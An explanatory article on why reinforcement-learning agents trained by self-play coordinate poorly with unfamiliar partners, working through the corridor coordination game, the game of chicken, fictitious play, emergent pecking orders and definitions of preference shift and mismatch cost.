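# Why agents trained by self-play fail with unseen teammates: the game of chicken and the case for preference shifts

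## Self-play and the problem of the unseen teammate

In self-play, an artificial agent trains by playing games with current or earlier copies of itself. The method dates back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, and many of the best-known game-playing systems since then have used it, including TD-Gammon in backgammon and AlphaZero in chess and Go. Self-play is attractive because an agent with a simulator can learn without human experts and practice as much as the available computing time allows.

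The drawback is that an agent trained by self-play may do poorly with other players. DORA, a self-play program for the board game Diplomacy, did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that play like people. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023), which studies when self-play carries over to new players, opens with this example. In purely cooperative games, an agent can fail completely with a new teammate, for reasons that have little to do with skill. Explaining why takes a few terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

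### Passing in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other down a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right, or both keep left, they pass; otherwise they bump. Score a clean pass as 1 for each walker and a bump as 0:

| | right | left |
|---|---|---|
| **right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation or history. The walkers in the corridor have nothing to observe, so a policy is just the probability p of keeping right. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects over one play of the game, and training aims to raise its expected value. A *best response* to a given partner is a policy with the highest expected return against that partner. Against someone who keeps right with probability p, keeping right has an expected return of p and keeping left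 has 1 − p, so the best response is right when p is above one half and left when it is below. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The corridor has three: both walkers keep right, both keep left, or both toss a coin and pass half the time.

Neither side of the corridor is better than the other. People who settle on one anyway have a *convention*, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and succeeds only if the partner follows it too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969. His central game, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it, has exactly the payoffs above and can be read as two drivers choosing a side of the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that driving on the right in the United States is a convention, whereas eating and sleeping are not, even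 though everybody does them. In richer games, conventions also carry information. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe them as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, as when a card player's hint about one card tells a partner something about another.

In self-play, both walkers in the corridor use the same p, so they pass with probability p² + (1 − p)². The slope of that expression is 4p − 2, which is positive above one half and negative below it. A training run that starts slightly above one half therefore ends at always-right, and one that starts slightly below ends at always-left. Both runs reach a perfect score, and only the random starting point determines which convention each one learns.

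### Where the partners come from

Designers have tried training the learner with a more varied set of players than exact copies of itself. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting schemes in common terms. Each scheme has a pool of policies (called the menagerie), a rule for drawing the other players from the pool, and a rule for which policies enter and leave it.

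In the simplest scheme, naive self-play, the pool holds only the current policy, so every other player changes whenever the learner does. Other schemes keep frozen copies from earlier in training and draw partners from all of them or only the more recent ones. Designers can also mix the two. The system that reached superhuman play in the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past selves. In population play, several learners train in parallel and share a pool. Each draws players of about its own strength, and altered copies of other members replace weak ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes league training, which extends population play by adding "exploiters", some of which train only to find best responses to the main agents.

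Under the definition that Hernandez and colleagues adopt, every policy in any of these pools must derive, at least indirectly, from the policy in training, so even a very large pool holds only what one training history produced. In the corridor, a learner that practises with its past selves meets a few early policies that choose a side almost at random, then many that walk on the right. A population may do no better, because members who play one another earn more by matching, which pushes them towards the same side.

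The same researchers tested several training schemes on a ten-round game of repeated rock-paper-scissors in which players could remember the last three rounds. They saved a frozen copy of the learner after each of 100 updates and played the copies against each other. Under naive self-play, the learner beat its immediate predecessor but alternately won and lost against older copies. A learner that trained against the recent half of its history tended to beat the copies inside that window and lose to those just outside it. Training against the full history came closest to steady progress. These results come from single training runs, and they are only indirect evidence about teammates because rock-paper-scissors is competitive.

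### Why opponents are easier than teammates

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a narrow training history need not matter. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes two properties that make such games safe. An equilibrium policy does not lose in expectation against any opponent, and equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so one player's policy from one equilibrium and the other player's policy from another still form an equilibrium.

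The argument is short. Take an equilibrium A, in which player 1 uses A₁ and player 2 uses A₂, and write u for player 1's expected payoff. Player 2 is playing a best response, which in a zero-sum game means holding u as low as it will go. Anything else player 2 might do leaves player 1 with at least as much. That floor is the *value* of the game. Now let a separate training run find another equilibrium, B. Then

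u(A₁, A₂) ≤ u(A₁, B₂) ≤ u(B₁, B₂).

The first step holds because A₂ was the most damaging reply to A₁, and the second because B₁ is the best reply to B₂. Swapping A and B gives a chain in the other direction, so all these payoffs are equal, and agents from separate runs get the same payoffs together as they got in training. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who throws each hand a third of the time breaks even against everyone. The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which naive self-play can fail to do, as the cycling shows.

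In the corridor the first step of the argument breaks down. A partner's best response is now the action that helps most, so it puts no floor under what happens when the partner does something else. MacQueen and Wright use this very game, with actions labelled a and b. One player learns a in self-play and another learns b in a separate run. Each plays its half of a perfectly good equilibrium, and together they score 0. MacQueen and Wright measure the exposure by a policy's *vulnerability*, its payoff in training minus its worst payoff against any set of new players under consideration:

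Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′), with the minimum over all s′ in S′.

Here s is the set of policies from training, sᵢ is player i's own part of it, and S′ is the set of policy combinations that the new players might use. A policy of always walking on the right has a vulnerability of 1 − 0 = 1, even if S′ contains only partners trained by self-play. A policy of choosing sides by coin toss has a vulnerability of 0, because it gets one half with every partner. Since vulnerability measures only the drop in payoff, a policy can score very well by being equally mediocre with every partner.

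The coin-tosser's guaranteed half is still more than the two mismatched experts earn. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) make the point more generally in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. When a non-zero-sum game has several equilibria and the players follow different ones, both can earn less than their security level, the payoff each could have guaranteed whatever the other did.

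Self-play is still safe in some games with more than two players. Poker programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at tables of several players, though no theorem guaranteed that they would. MacQueen and Wright try to explain this using *polymatrix* games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, one with each neighbour. If all the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, self-play with any algorithm that drives regret to zero yields a Nash equilibrium. Regret is what a player loses by not having stuck to the best single action.

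Their three-player game Offense-Defense shows that this is still not enough. Players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. When 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel and player 0 has no reason to defend. No player then gains by switching actions alone, but players 1 and 2 lose nothing by switching either. If both attack player 0 while player 0 is relaxing, player 0 loses 2β, where β is the damage from one attack.

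The missing condition is *subgame stability*, which requires any equilibrium of the whole game to also be an equilibrium, to within a small amount γ, of each two-player game inside it. If the payoffs of an n-player game differ by at most δ from those of a subgame-stable, constant-sum polymatrix game, the vulnerability of a self-play policy is guaranteed to be at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

MacQueen and Wright tested this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. Across the policies that self-play produced, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, and the bound was about two and a half times the vulnerability they measured. They conjecture that full-size poker behaves the same way. δ and γ were both much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

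The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the corridor. The walkers' payoffs sum to 2 when they pass and to 0 when they bump. The nearest constant-sum game gives each walker one half whatever happens, so δ is one half, γ is 0, and the bound is 1, which is the whole payoff.

### Testing with strangers

Researchers expose the problem with *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training runs play together. In the corridor, agents that score 1 with their training partners average one half in cross-play, because half the pairs match. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right and then crash half the time. The paired agents may come from the same training algorithm or different ones, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot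 Coordination* (2026) treats these as two separate measures. A drop in the cross-play score shows that a convention existed, as Fukushima and Puphal observe, but not what the convention was or where in the game it operated.

*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with a partner never met before, with no further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a problem for designers. Several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. The firms can agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the strategies that the rule produces. Which rule should they choose? (Their own proposal, Other-Play, has the agent practise with partners who break the game's symmetries differently.)

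Conventions can clash without self-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models a written description of a game called Cat and Dog. One player, Alice, sees an animal, and her partner Bob can guess which it is, gaining or losing 10 points. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view. If they haven't agreed on what the light means, the sound choice is to remove the wall and take a sure 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither reading of the light had any inherent advantage, and then used the light to mean "cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read it as "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below 5. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did, so newer models don't necessarily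 do better.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the older research problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces its formal statement to Peter Stone and colleagues, who challenged researchers to build an agent that can work with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. The designer controls one agent, cannot arrange anything with the others beforehand, and cannot change how they behave. The agent can usually watch its teammates and adjust. Work on self-play has a similar approach, which *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) calls "propose, then adapt". The agent starts with a solution that suits copies of itself and changes its strategy if the other player turns out not to be a copy. An agent that meets another only once in a corridor has no time to adapt this way.

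The two problems also differ in who the strangers are. An ad hoc agent must work with whatever teammates it gets, whereas the strict zero-shot setting of Hu and colleagues assumes partners who also trained to meet strangers. This assumption can change which policy is best. Suppose the walkers may also stop and edge past each other, which gives each a reward of 0.9 if both do it and nothing if only one does. If the partners come from ordinary self-play, and half walk on the right and half on the left, stopping gets no reward, and the best an agent can do is pick a side and pass half the time. If the partners were also trained to meet strangers, they can all settle on stopping, because it is the only good option without a mirror image, and each gets 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues likewise note that a best response to a population of self-play agents can be quite different from the best policy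 when every agent expects strangers.

Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards, while other work applies the term to any new partner. The distinction matters because agents with different rewards may have different aims. Ad hoc teamwork allows this as long as those aims do not conflict with the common task, but in the game of chicken they do conflict, since each player would rather the other gave way. An unfamiliar partner may therefore choose a different action because it learned another convention or because it has different preferences. An agent trained only with copies of itself may have met neither kind of partner. Designers cannot supply every possible partner in training, so they must choose partners that prepare the agent for those it has not met.

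## What self-play learns in the game of chicken

The walkers in the corridor want the same outcome, so they only have to settle on a side. In the game of chicken, the players also disagree about which outcome is best. Each can press for the larger share (*hawk*) or give way (*dove*). A hawk does very well against a dove, but two hawks both do very badly. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves is the "chicken".

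Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, their suite of tests with unfamiliar players, built a small video game around chicken with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | dove | hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **dove** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **hawk** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response to a hawk is dove, which earns 2 instead of 0, and the best response to a dove is hawk, which earns 5 instead of 3. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In each, one player plays hawk and gets 5, while the other plays dove and gets 2. Two doves are not in equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to hawk.

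There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Suppose the partner plays dove with probability x. Then dove earns 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x on average, hawk earns 5x, and the advantage of dove over hawk is

(2 + x) − 5x = 2 − 4x.

The advantage is zero when x is one half. If both players choose dove half the time, neither can gain by changing, and all four cells of the table are equally likely. A quarter of the games therefore end with two hawks, who earn nothing, and each player earns 2.5 on average. This mixed equilibrium is a poor result for both players, because two doves would earn 3 each, and a hawk and a dove would earn 3.5 on average.

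Biologists call the game hawk-dove. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used games of this kind to explain why animals of the same species often settle contests without serious injury. In the standard version, two animals compete for a resource worth v, and losing a fight between hawks reduces an animal's payoff by c, which is greater than v. The population is stable when a fraction v/c plays hawk.

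### One policy playing both sides

In the simplest kind of self-play, a single policy controls both players. Let x be its probability of playing dove. If training is selfish, each player's own reward determines whether its action becomes more or less likely. Dove's expected reward minus hawk's is 2 − 4x, so the policy shifts towards dove when x is below 0.5 and towards hawk when x is above it. If x is 0.9, hawk earns 4.5 and dove only 2.9, so x falls. If x is 0.2, dove earns 2.2 and hawk only 1, so x rises. With small steps, training ends at 0.5 from any starting point except 0 and 1, where the policy never plays the other action and so can't learn from it.

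A standard model of this process is the *replicator equation*, in which an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 4x).

In the corridor, by contrast, a shared policy moves away from a probability of one half, because the game rewards two copies for acting alike, which is easy for them. Chicken rewards them for acting differently, which they can do only by chance because they have no way to tell themselves apart.

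*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) explains the difference more generally. In a generic symmetric game (one without special coincidences in the payoffs) where everyone draws on the same population of strategies, each equilibrium has an *index* of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. The paper proves that every equilibrium with index +1 is learnable, meaning that at least one short-sighted learning rule converges to it from nearby starting points. Earlier work had shown that equilibria with index −1 are not learnable. The corridor has two learnable equilibria, always right and always left, and an unlearnable one at the coin toss. In chicken, the mediocre mixture is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so its index must be +1 and a shared policy can learn it.

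The mixture's one advantage is that every training run ends there, so agents from separate runs earn 2.5 together, just as they did in training. A cross-play test would show no drop in score, but it also wouldn't show that the agents could have done better.

### Two separate learners

Learning goes differently if each player has its own policy. Let x₁ and x₂ be the players' probabilities of playing dove. Player 1's advantage from playing dove rather than hawk is now 2 − 4x₂, and player 2's is 2 − 4x₁. Suppose both start near one half, but player 1 happens to play dove 55% of the time. Player 2 then does better with hawk and drifts towards it. That makes dove more attractive to player 1, and as player 1 drifts towards dove, hawk becomes more attractive to player 2.

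The replicator equation shows how fast this happens. Write a and b for the distances of x₁ and x₂ from one half. Close to the mixture, the equations for the two players reduce to

da/dt ≈ −b and db/dt ≈ −a.

Adding the two equations gives d(a + b)/dt ≈ −(a + b), so any tendency the players share dies out. Subtracting them gives d(a − b)/dt ≈ a − b, so any difference between the players grows exponentially. When both players share a policy, a and b are always equal, so there is no difference to grow. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) make the same point geometrically in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, where the single population is the two-population system confined to the line x₁ = x₂, and the mixture is stable on that line.

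Two separate learners therefore end up as a hawk and a dove. Their average payoff is 3.5, one point more than with the shared policy, but the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets only 2, which is less than it would get in the mixed equilibrium.

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, found this pattern in a navigation task. They trained two deep Q-learning agents, whose neural networks estimate the long-run reward of each action, to cross a 64-by-64 grid from mirror-image starting positions. Collisions carried a large penalty and every step a small one. One agent learned to walk straight to its goal, while the other learned to step aside when they met head-on and to wait when their paths crossed at a right angle. The agent that happened to reach its goal first in training became the one that walked straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe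 had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents gave way a little.

People behave in much the same way. Oprea and colleagues ran eight laboratory sessions, nearly all with 12 students, who could switch between hawk and dove at any time during two-minute periods. Two doves earned 9 each, a hawk facing a dove earned 15 and the dove 3, and two hawks earned nothing, so the mixed equilibrium is two-thirds hawks. In half of the periods everyone played everyone, and in the other half two fixed groups played only each other. The students did not know which arrangement they were in.

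The share of hawks reached about two-thirds within seconds when everyone played everyone, and stayed there. When the groups played each other instead, the share of hawks by the end of a period was about 60 percentage points higher in the more hawkish group than in the other. The gap was 23 points when everyone played everyone, and chance alone would produce 21. Total earnings rose from 55% of the maximum to 77%, but so did inequality. The groups had not fully separated after two minutes, so the experiment confirms that they move apart as the theory predicts, but not that they separate completely.

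Real training pools often fall between these two cases, because a learner may meet both its own copies and other learners. In *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, Martínez Martínez studies hawk-dove with such mixtures and identifies three regimes, one of which appears in neither simple model. With the Melting Pot payoffs, the replicator equations give only two regimes. Two learners both keep mixing if each plays more than half of its games against its own copies, and they split into a hawk and a dove if they mostly play each other.

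Even a single neural network can behave like two learners if it observes whether it is player 1 or player 2, because it can then learn a separate probability for each position. It can settle on "player 1 is the hawk" in one training run and just as easily on "player 2 is the hawk" in another.

That arbitrariness is where cross-play hurts. Take many independent runs, each with one hawk and one dove, and pair agents from different runs at random. A quarter of the pairs are two hawks and earn 0, a quarter are two doves and earn 3 each, and half are a hawk and a dove and earn 3.5 on average. The overall average is

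¼ × 0 + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 3.5 = 2.5.

The agents lose everything they gained by specialising, and their average payoff falls back to that of the mixture. Payoffs are also uneven across pairs. Two hawks from different runs clash every time they meet, as long as neither learns anything new, whereas randomising players clash only occasionally.

### Paying both players the team total

Designers who want cooperation often reward every agent with the sum of all payoffs. Suppose a shared policy that cannot tell the players apart trains on this reward. Two doves produce a total of 6, a hawk and a dove produce 7, and two hawks produce 0, so the expected total is

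6x² + 7 × 2x(1 − x) = 14x − 8x².

The slope is 14 − 16x, so the maximum is at x = 7/8. At that point the policy plays dove seven times out of eight and earns about 3.06 per player, compared with 3 for always playing dove. Occasionally playing hawk helps because a hawk usually meets a dove, and together they earn one point more than two doves do. This result is specific to the Melting Pot payoffs. In the standard biological version, two doves share what a hawk would have taken from a dove, so the totals are equal and the best shared policy always plays dove.

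Selfish training stops at x = 1/2 because it leaves out the effect on the partner. Playing dove instead of hawk raises the partner's expected payoff by 5 − 4x and changes the player's own by 2 − 4x. The combined gain is 7 − 8x, which is positive until x reaches 7/8.

The team reward improves the shared policy but does not protect it from unfamiliar agents with other goals. A selfish agent trained against this cooperative policy would always play hawk and receive almost 4.4, while the cooperative policy would receive 1.75.

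The team reward also doesn't solve the problem for two separate learners. Their interests no longer conflict, because both do best with one hawk and one dove, and the reward is the same whichever of them is the hawk. But the game is then much like the corridor, with two equally good conventions, and independent runs will again assign the roles arbitrarily. Pairing players at random across runs again gives an average of 2.5 per player. Cross-play therefore fails even without a conflict of interest, though the conflict does make chicken harsher for the player who ends up as the dove.

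### Answering the past

The learners so far have responded to their partner's current policy, but a learner that trains with frozen past copies responds to past policies. The simplest model of this is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player assumes that the partner will choose each action as often as it has in the past.

*Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) defines fictitious play with explicit starting beliefs. A player begins with a weight for each of the partner's actions. After every round, the player adds 1 to the weight of the action the partner took. The player then divides each weight by the sum of the weights to forecast the partner's next action, and chooses the best response to that forecast.

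In chicken, the rule means playing hawk whenever more past partners played dove than hawk. If 80% of them played dove, the expected payoff is 4 for hawk and only 2.8 for dove. Agents that learn from mostly dovish partners therefore all learn to play hawk. Although this is the right response to each agent's history, two such agents earn nothing when they meet because both play hawk.

Let two identical players start with a weight of 1 on dove and 0.5 on hawk. The first four rounds go as follows:

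| Round | Weight on dove, hawk | Forecast of dove | Dove promises | Hawk promises | Both play | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | hawk | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 | dove | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1.5 | 0.57 | 2.57 | 2.86 | hawk | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2.5 | 0.44 | 2.44 | 2.22 | dove | 3 |

The pattern repeats forever. After every even round, dove leads by 0.5 and both players choose hawk. After every odd round, hawk leads by 0.5 and both choose dove. They average 1.5, well below the 2.5 of the mixed equilibrium. Each would do better by ignoring the other and always choosing dove, which earns at least 2 whatever the partner does.

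By the traditional standard, though, this is a success, because the frequencies of the players' actions converge. Foster and Young report that fictitious play converges in every game with two players and two actions each, which Miyasawa proved in 1961. Here, each player's history approaches half dove and half hawk, as in the mixed equilibrium. But players who really randomised would end up as a hawk and a dove in half of their games, and these two never do. Fudenberg and Kreps object to the traditional standard because beliefs settle while the chosen actions keep switching, and because players who choose independently can still look coordinated to an observer. They propose that learning should count as convergent only if the players' intended behaviour converges.

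Whether the players get stuck depends partly on the payoffs. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* responds to the complaint that a fictitious player can average less than it could guarantee by itself, with the result that in two-action coordination games, players with full memory almost surely coordinate from some point on. Chicken becomes such a game if one player's action labels are swapped. The Melting Pot payoffs are an exception, and even players with different starting weights can get stuck. Because the tipping point is exactly one half, one observed hawk cancels one observed dove. If dove starts with a lead of 0.5 in one player's weights and 0.3 in the other's, the two still switch actions at the same time forever. With most other payoffs, players with different starting weights would eventually switch at different times.

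A single mistake is enough to separate them. Suppose player 2 plays dove by accident in round 1. Player 1 has now seen a dove and has weights of 2 and 0.5, so hawk looks even better. Player 2 has seen a hawk, has weights of 1 and 1.5, and chooses dove again. Every later round reinforces these choices. In *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, Benaïm and Hirsch prove that when small random shocks disturb the payoffs of a two-by-two game, the action frequencies almost surely converge, as long as the equilibria are not too numerous. They apply the result to games like chicken, which reward players for acting differently. Reinforcement learners explore at random, so they are unlikely to stay in lockstep forever in practice.

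The starting point still influences the outcome despite the noise. If player 1 begins by expecting a dove and player 2 by expecting a hawk, player 1 plays hawk and player 2 plays dove from the first round on, even though the game is the same for both. The students in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues showed a weaker form of this. The software gave everyone a random action at the start of each period. Groups returned to their roles from the previous period about 90% of the time when the random start clearly favoured those roles, and still did so about half the time when it clearly favoured the opposite ones.

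### Pecking orders in the Chicken Coop

A group of agents can preserve this kind of history even when its members change. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar et al., AAMAS 2024) extends chicken to groups in an environment called Chicken Coop. Each group has six agents with separate neural networks. In every episode, the environment pairs them at random, and each pair plays one round. An agent observes only its opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 5. The agents train only within their own group, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

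The payoffs are harsher than in Melting Pot. Two doves get 0 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 5 while the dove gets −2, and two hawks get −10 each. If the agents all used one policy and could not recognise one another, they would settle on playing dove with probability 8/13, and each would lose about 0.77 per game on average. A hawk and a dove average 1.5 each, so a group has much to gain from knowing in advance who will give way.

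Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents and report that every group converged to a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk against the other was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's rate against it. A typical agent played hawk against everyone below it and dove against everyone above it.

The groups formed 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times. Just 17 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. The other 231 put all six agents in a single ranking. About 280 random draws from the 720 possible rankings would produce roughly 230 different ones, so the place that an agent got looks like pure chance. But the rarity of cycles does not look like chance, because only about 2% of the hierarchies would have been free of cycles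 if each of the 15 pairs had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss. An agent that learns to press one opponent probably becomes more inclined to press others too, since the same network handles them all.

To test how much recognition matters, the researchers replaced a growing share of the identity numbers with random ones, in steps of 10%, and trained ten groups at each level. The less reliably the agents could identify their opponents, the weaker their dominance relationships became. An agent that cannot tell its opponents apart cannot play hawk against one and dove against another.

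These agents know how to treat particular partners, and that knowledge would be useless with agents from another group. Rachum and colleagues did not pair agents from different groups, but the likely result is easy to calculate. Suppose each agent acts on the identity number it sees, and the two groups' hierarchies are unrelated. A quarter of the pairs would then be two hawks, a quarter would be two doves, and the rest would be a hawk and a dove. The average payoff would fall from 1.5 to −1.75.

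They did test whether newcomers who train inside an existing group adopt its hierarchy. They first trained ten groups until the hierarchies were stable. They then moved between zero and four experienced agents from each group into a new one, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. They repeated this 30 times for each group and each number of experienced agents. They measured the share of relationships *between newcomers* that pointed the same way as in the original group. Chance would give 50%. With only two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%.

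The newcomers could reproduce relationships they had never seen because the experienced agents treated each newcomer according to its identity number. Suppose an experienced agent has learned to press number 3 and give way to number 5. Whoever becomes number 3 loses 10 by playing hawk against it and only 2 by playing dove, so it learns to give way. Whoever becomes number 5 learns to play hawk, because the experienced agent gives way. When these two newcomers meet, one already leans towards dove and the other towards hawk, and a small difference is enough for two separate learners to settle which of them gives way.

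This may account for most of the effect. In a ranking of six, at least one of two randomly chosen experienced agents ranks between the places of a given pair of newcomers half of the time. If the newcomers always get those relationships right and settle the others at random, they reproduce 75% of the original relationships on average, which is close to the 80% that Rachum and colleagues measured.

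Each newcomer learns its own best response to partners whose behaviour was fixed before it arrived, so the newcomers inherit a hierarchy without copying anyone's strategy. Low-ranking newcomers would gain if the order were reversed, but none can reverse it alone, because every attempt ends in a clash with a hawk that does not back down. Rachum and colleagues suggest that the process could repeat indefinitely, with each generation of newcomers training the next, so that eventually no agent from the original group remained.

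All the experiments used one learning algorithm, and in preliminary runs with higher learning rates the hierarchies became unstable, with agents holding a rank for a while and then moving to another. The newcomers also had time to train with the experienced agents, which an agent meeting strangers does not. Within these limits, the experiment shows that a few partners with settled habits can strongly shape what a learner becomes. The same untrained network became a dove or a hawk towards the same partner, depending on whether it was placed at number 3 or number 5.

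## What it means for a policy to be surprised

A new partner may prefer a different action than the training partners did, do things that rarely happened in training, or require a response that the learner does not give. Any of these could count as a surprise, and each can occur without the others, but only the last lowers the learner's return below what it could have been.

### A different preferred action

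Chicken supplies the standard example: the teammates in training may have learned to prefer dove, while the unseen ones lean towards hawk. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, describe this in terms of the preferred action, the one to which a policy π gives the highest probability for an observation o:

preferred action for o = arg maxₐ π(a | o).

A *preference shift* occurs when the new partner's preferred action for the same observation differs from that of the training partners.

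Under this definition, a preference shift depends only on which action a partner plays most often. If the training partners play dove with probability 0.55 and the new partner plays it with probability 0.45, the preference has shifted, though an observer would need many rounds to notice. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is much larger but is not a shift, because dove is still the preferred action. The definition doesn't cover a partner that plays dove exactly half the time, because such a partner has no single preferred action. Feng and colleagues therefore do more than make stand-in partners as random as possible, since that would only leave the old favourite tied with the other actions.

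A preference shift also doesn't have to change the best response. It does in the Melting Pot version of chicken, but only because the best response there happens to switch at one half. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) uses different payoffs. Two drivers who swerve get 1 each, two who go straight get −1 each, and when only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. Against a partner that swerves with probability x, swerving earns x on average and going straight earns 9x − 1, so going straight is better when x is above 1/8. A partner that swerves 40% of the time instead of 90% has shifted its preference, but the best response is still to go straight. If the partner swerves 10% of the time instead of 20%, its preference is the same, but the learner should switch to swerving.

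### An improbable action

In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. If an agent expects its teammate to play dove with probability 0.95, a dove carries 0.07 bits of surprise and a hawk carries 4.3. When rounds are independent, the bits add up, so five hawks in a row carry almost 22 bits, equivalent to a probability of one in 3.2 million.

This measure does not always match the definition of a preference shift. Suppose the agent expects 95% doves and meets a partner that tosses a coin. The average surprise rises from 0.29 bits per round to 2.2, although the partner has no preferred action and so there is no preference shift. But the preference shift from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the average only from 0.99 bits to 1.02.

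A policy gives probabilities only for the agent's own actions, so a forecast of the partner's actions has to come from somewhere else, such as the frequencies in the training data or a separate predictive model. Some agents have a predictive model. Zintgraf and colleagues train one network to predict the partner's future actions and another to choose the agent's own. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence model that predicts actions, observations and rewards together. But even a perfect measure of improbability would not show whether the agent should act differently, because a partner's hawk carries the same 4.3 bits whether the agent plays hawk or dove.

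### What a mismatch costs

The cost of a policy with a given partner is the return that a best response to that partner would have earned, minus the return that the policy did earn. With the Melting Pot payoffs, the costs in chicken are:

| Agent plays | Partner plays | Agent earns | Best response earns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hawk | dove | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| hawk | hawk | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| dove | dove | 3 | 5 | 2 |
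| dove | hawk | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The standard example, with doves in training and hawks in the test, is therefore incomplete. An agent that learned to exploit doves plays hawk, so it earns nothing against another hawk and loses 2, but an agent that learned to play dove is already playing the best response to a hawk. The second case can arise when one network controls every agent, as in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, because the learner then prefers dove for the same observations as its partners.

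Cost is also different from a fall in return. A dove that trained with doves earned 3 and now earns 2 against a hawk, but no other action would have earned more. A dove that trained with hawks earned 2 and now earns 3 against a dove. Its return has risen, but it would have earned 2 more by playing hawk. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability compares the new payoff with the payoff in training, so it would show a loss in the first case and none in the second.

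The gap between self-play and cross-play scores has the same weakness. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses this gap to measure how much performance agents lose when their conventions don't match. Agents that play chicken's mixed equilibrium score the same in self-play and cross-play, yet they earn 1 less than the best response would against a partner committed to either action.

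*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of tools for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, divides the two returns instead of subtracting them. A hawk facing a hawk then scores 0 and a dove facing a dove scores 0.6, although subtraction gives 2 for both. The ratio makes it easier to compare results across partners of different ability. In most games nobody knows the exact best response, so *ZSC-Eval* trains an approximate one for each test partner. In a small football scenario, an agent trained by self-play earned about 20% as much as these approximate best responses, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners earned between 66% and 81%.

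How much return an agent loses by not adapting to a preference shift depends on the game. In pure coordination games like the corridor, an agent that has learned to match its partners loses all its return whenever their preference shifts. Agapiou and colleagues also include a version in which matching on one colour gives a reward of 1, on another 2 and on a third 3. If an agent has learned to choose the best colour and meets a partner committed to the worst, its return falls from 3 to 0. Only 1 of that drop comes from not adapting, because no agent could earn more than 1 with that partner.

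The prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case. In the Melting Pot version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, defecting is the best response to both actions, so a defector can't do better by switching, however the other player's behavior shifts, even though its return may fall from 5 to 1.

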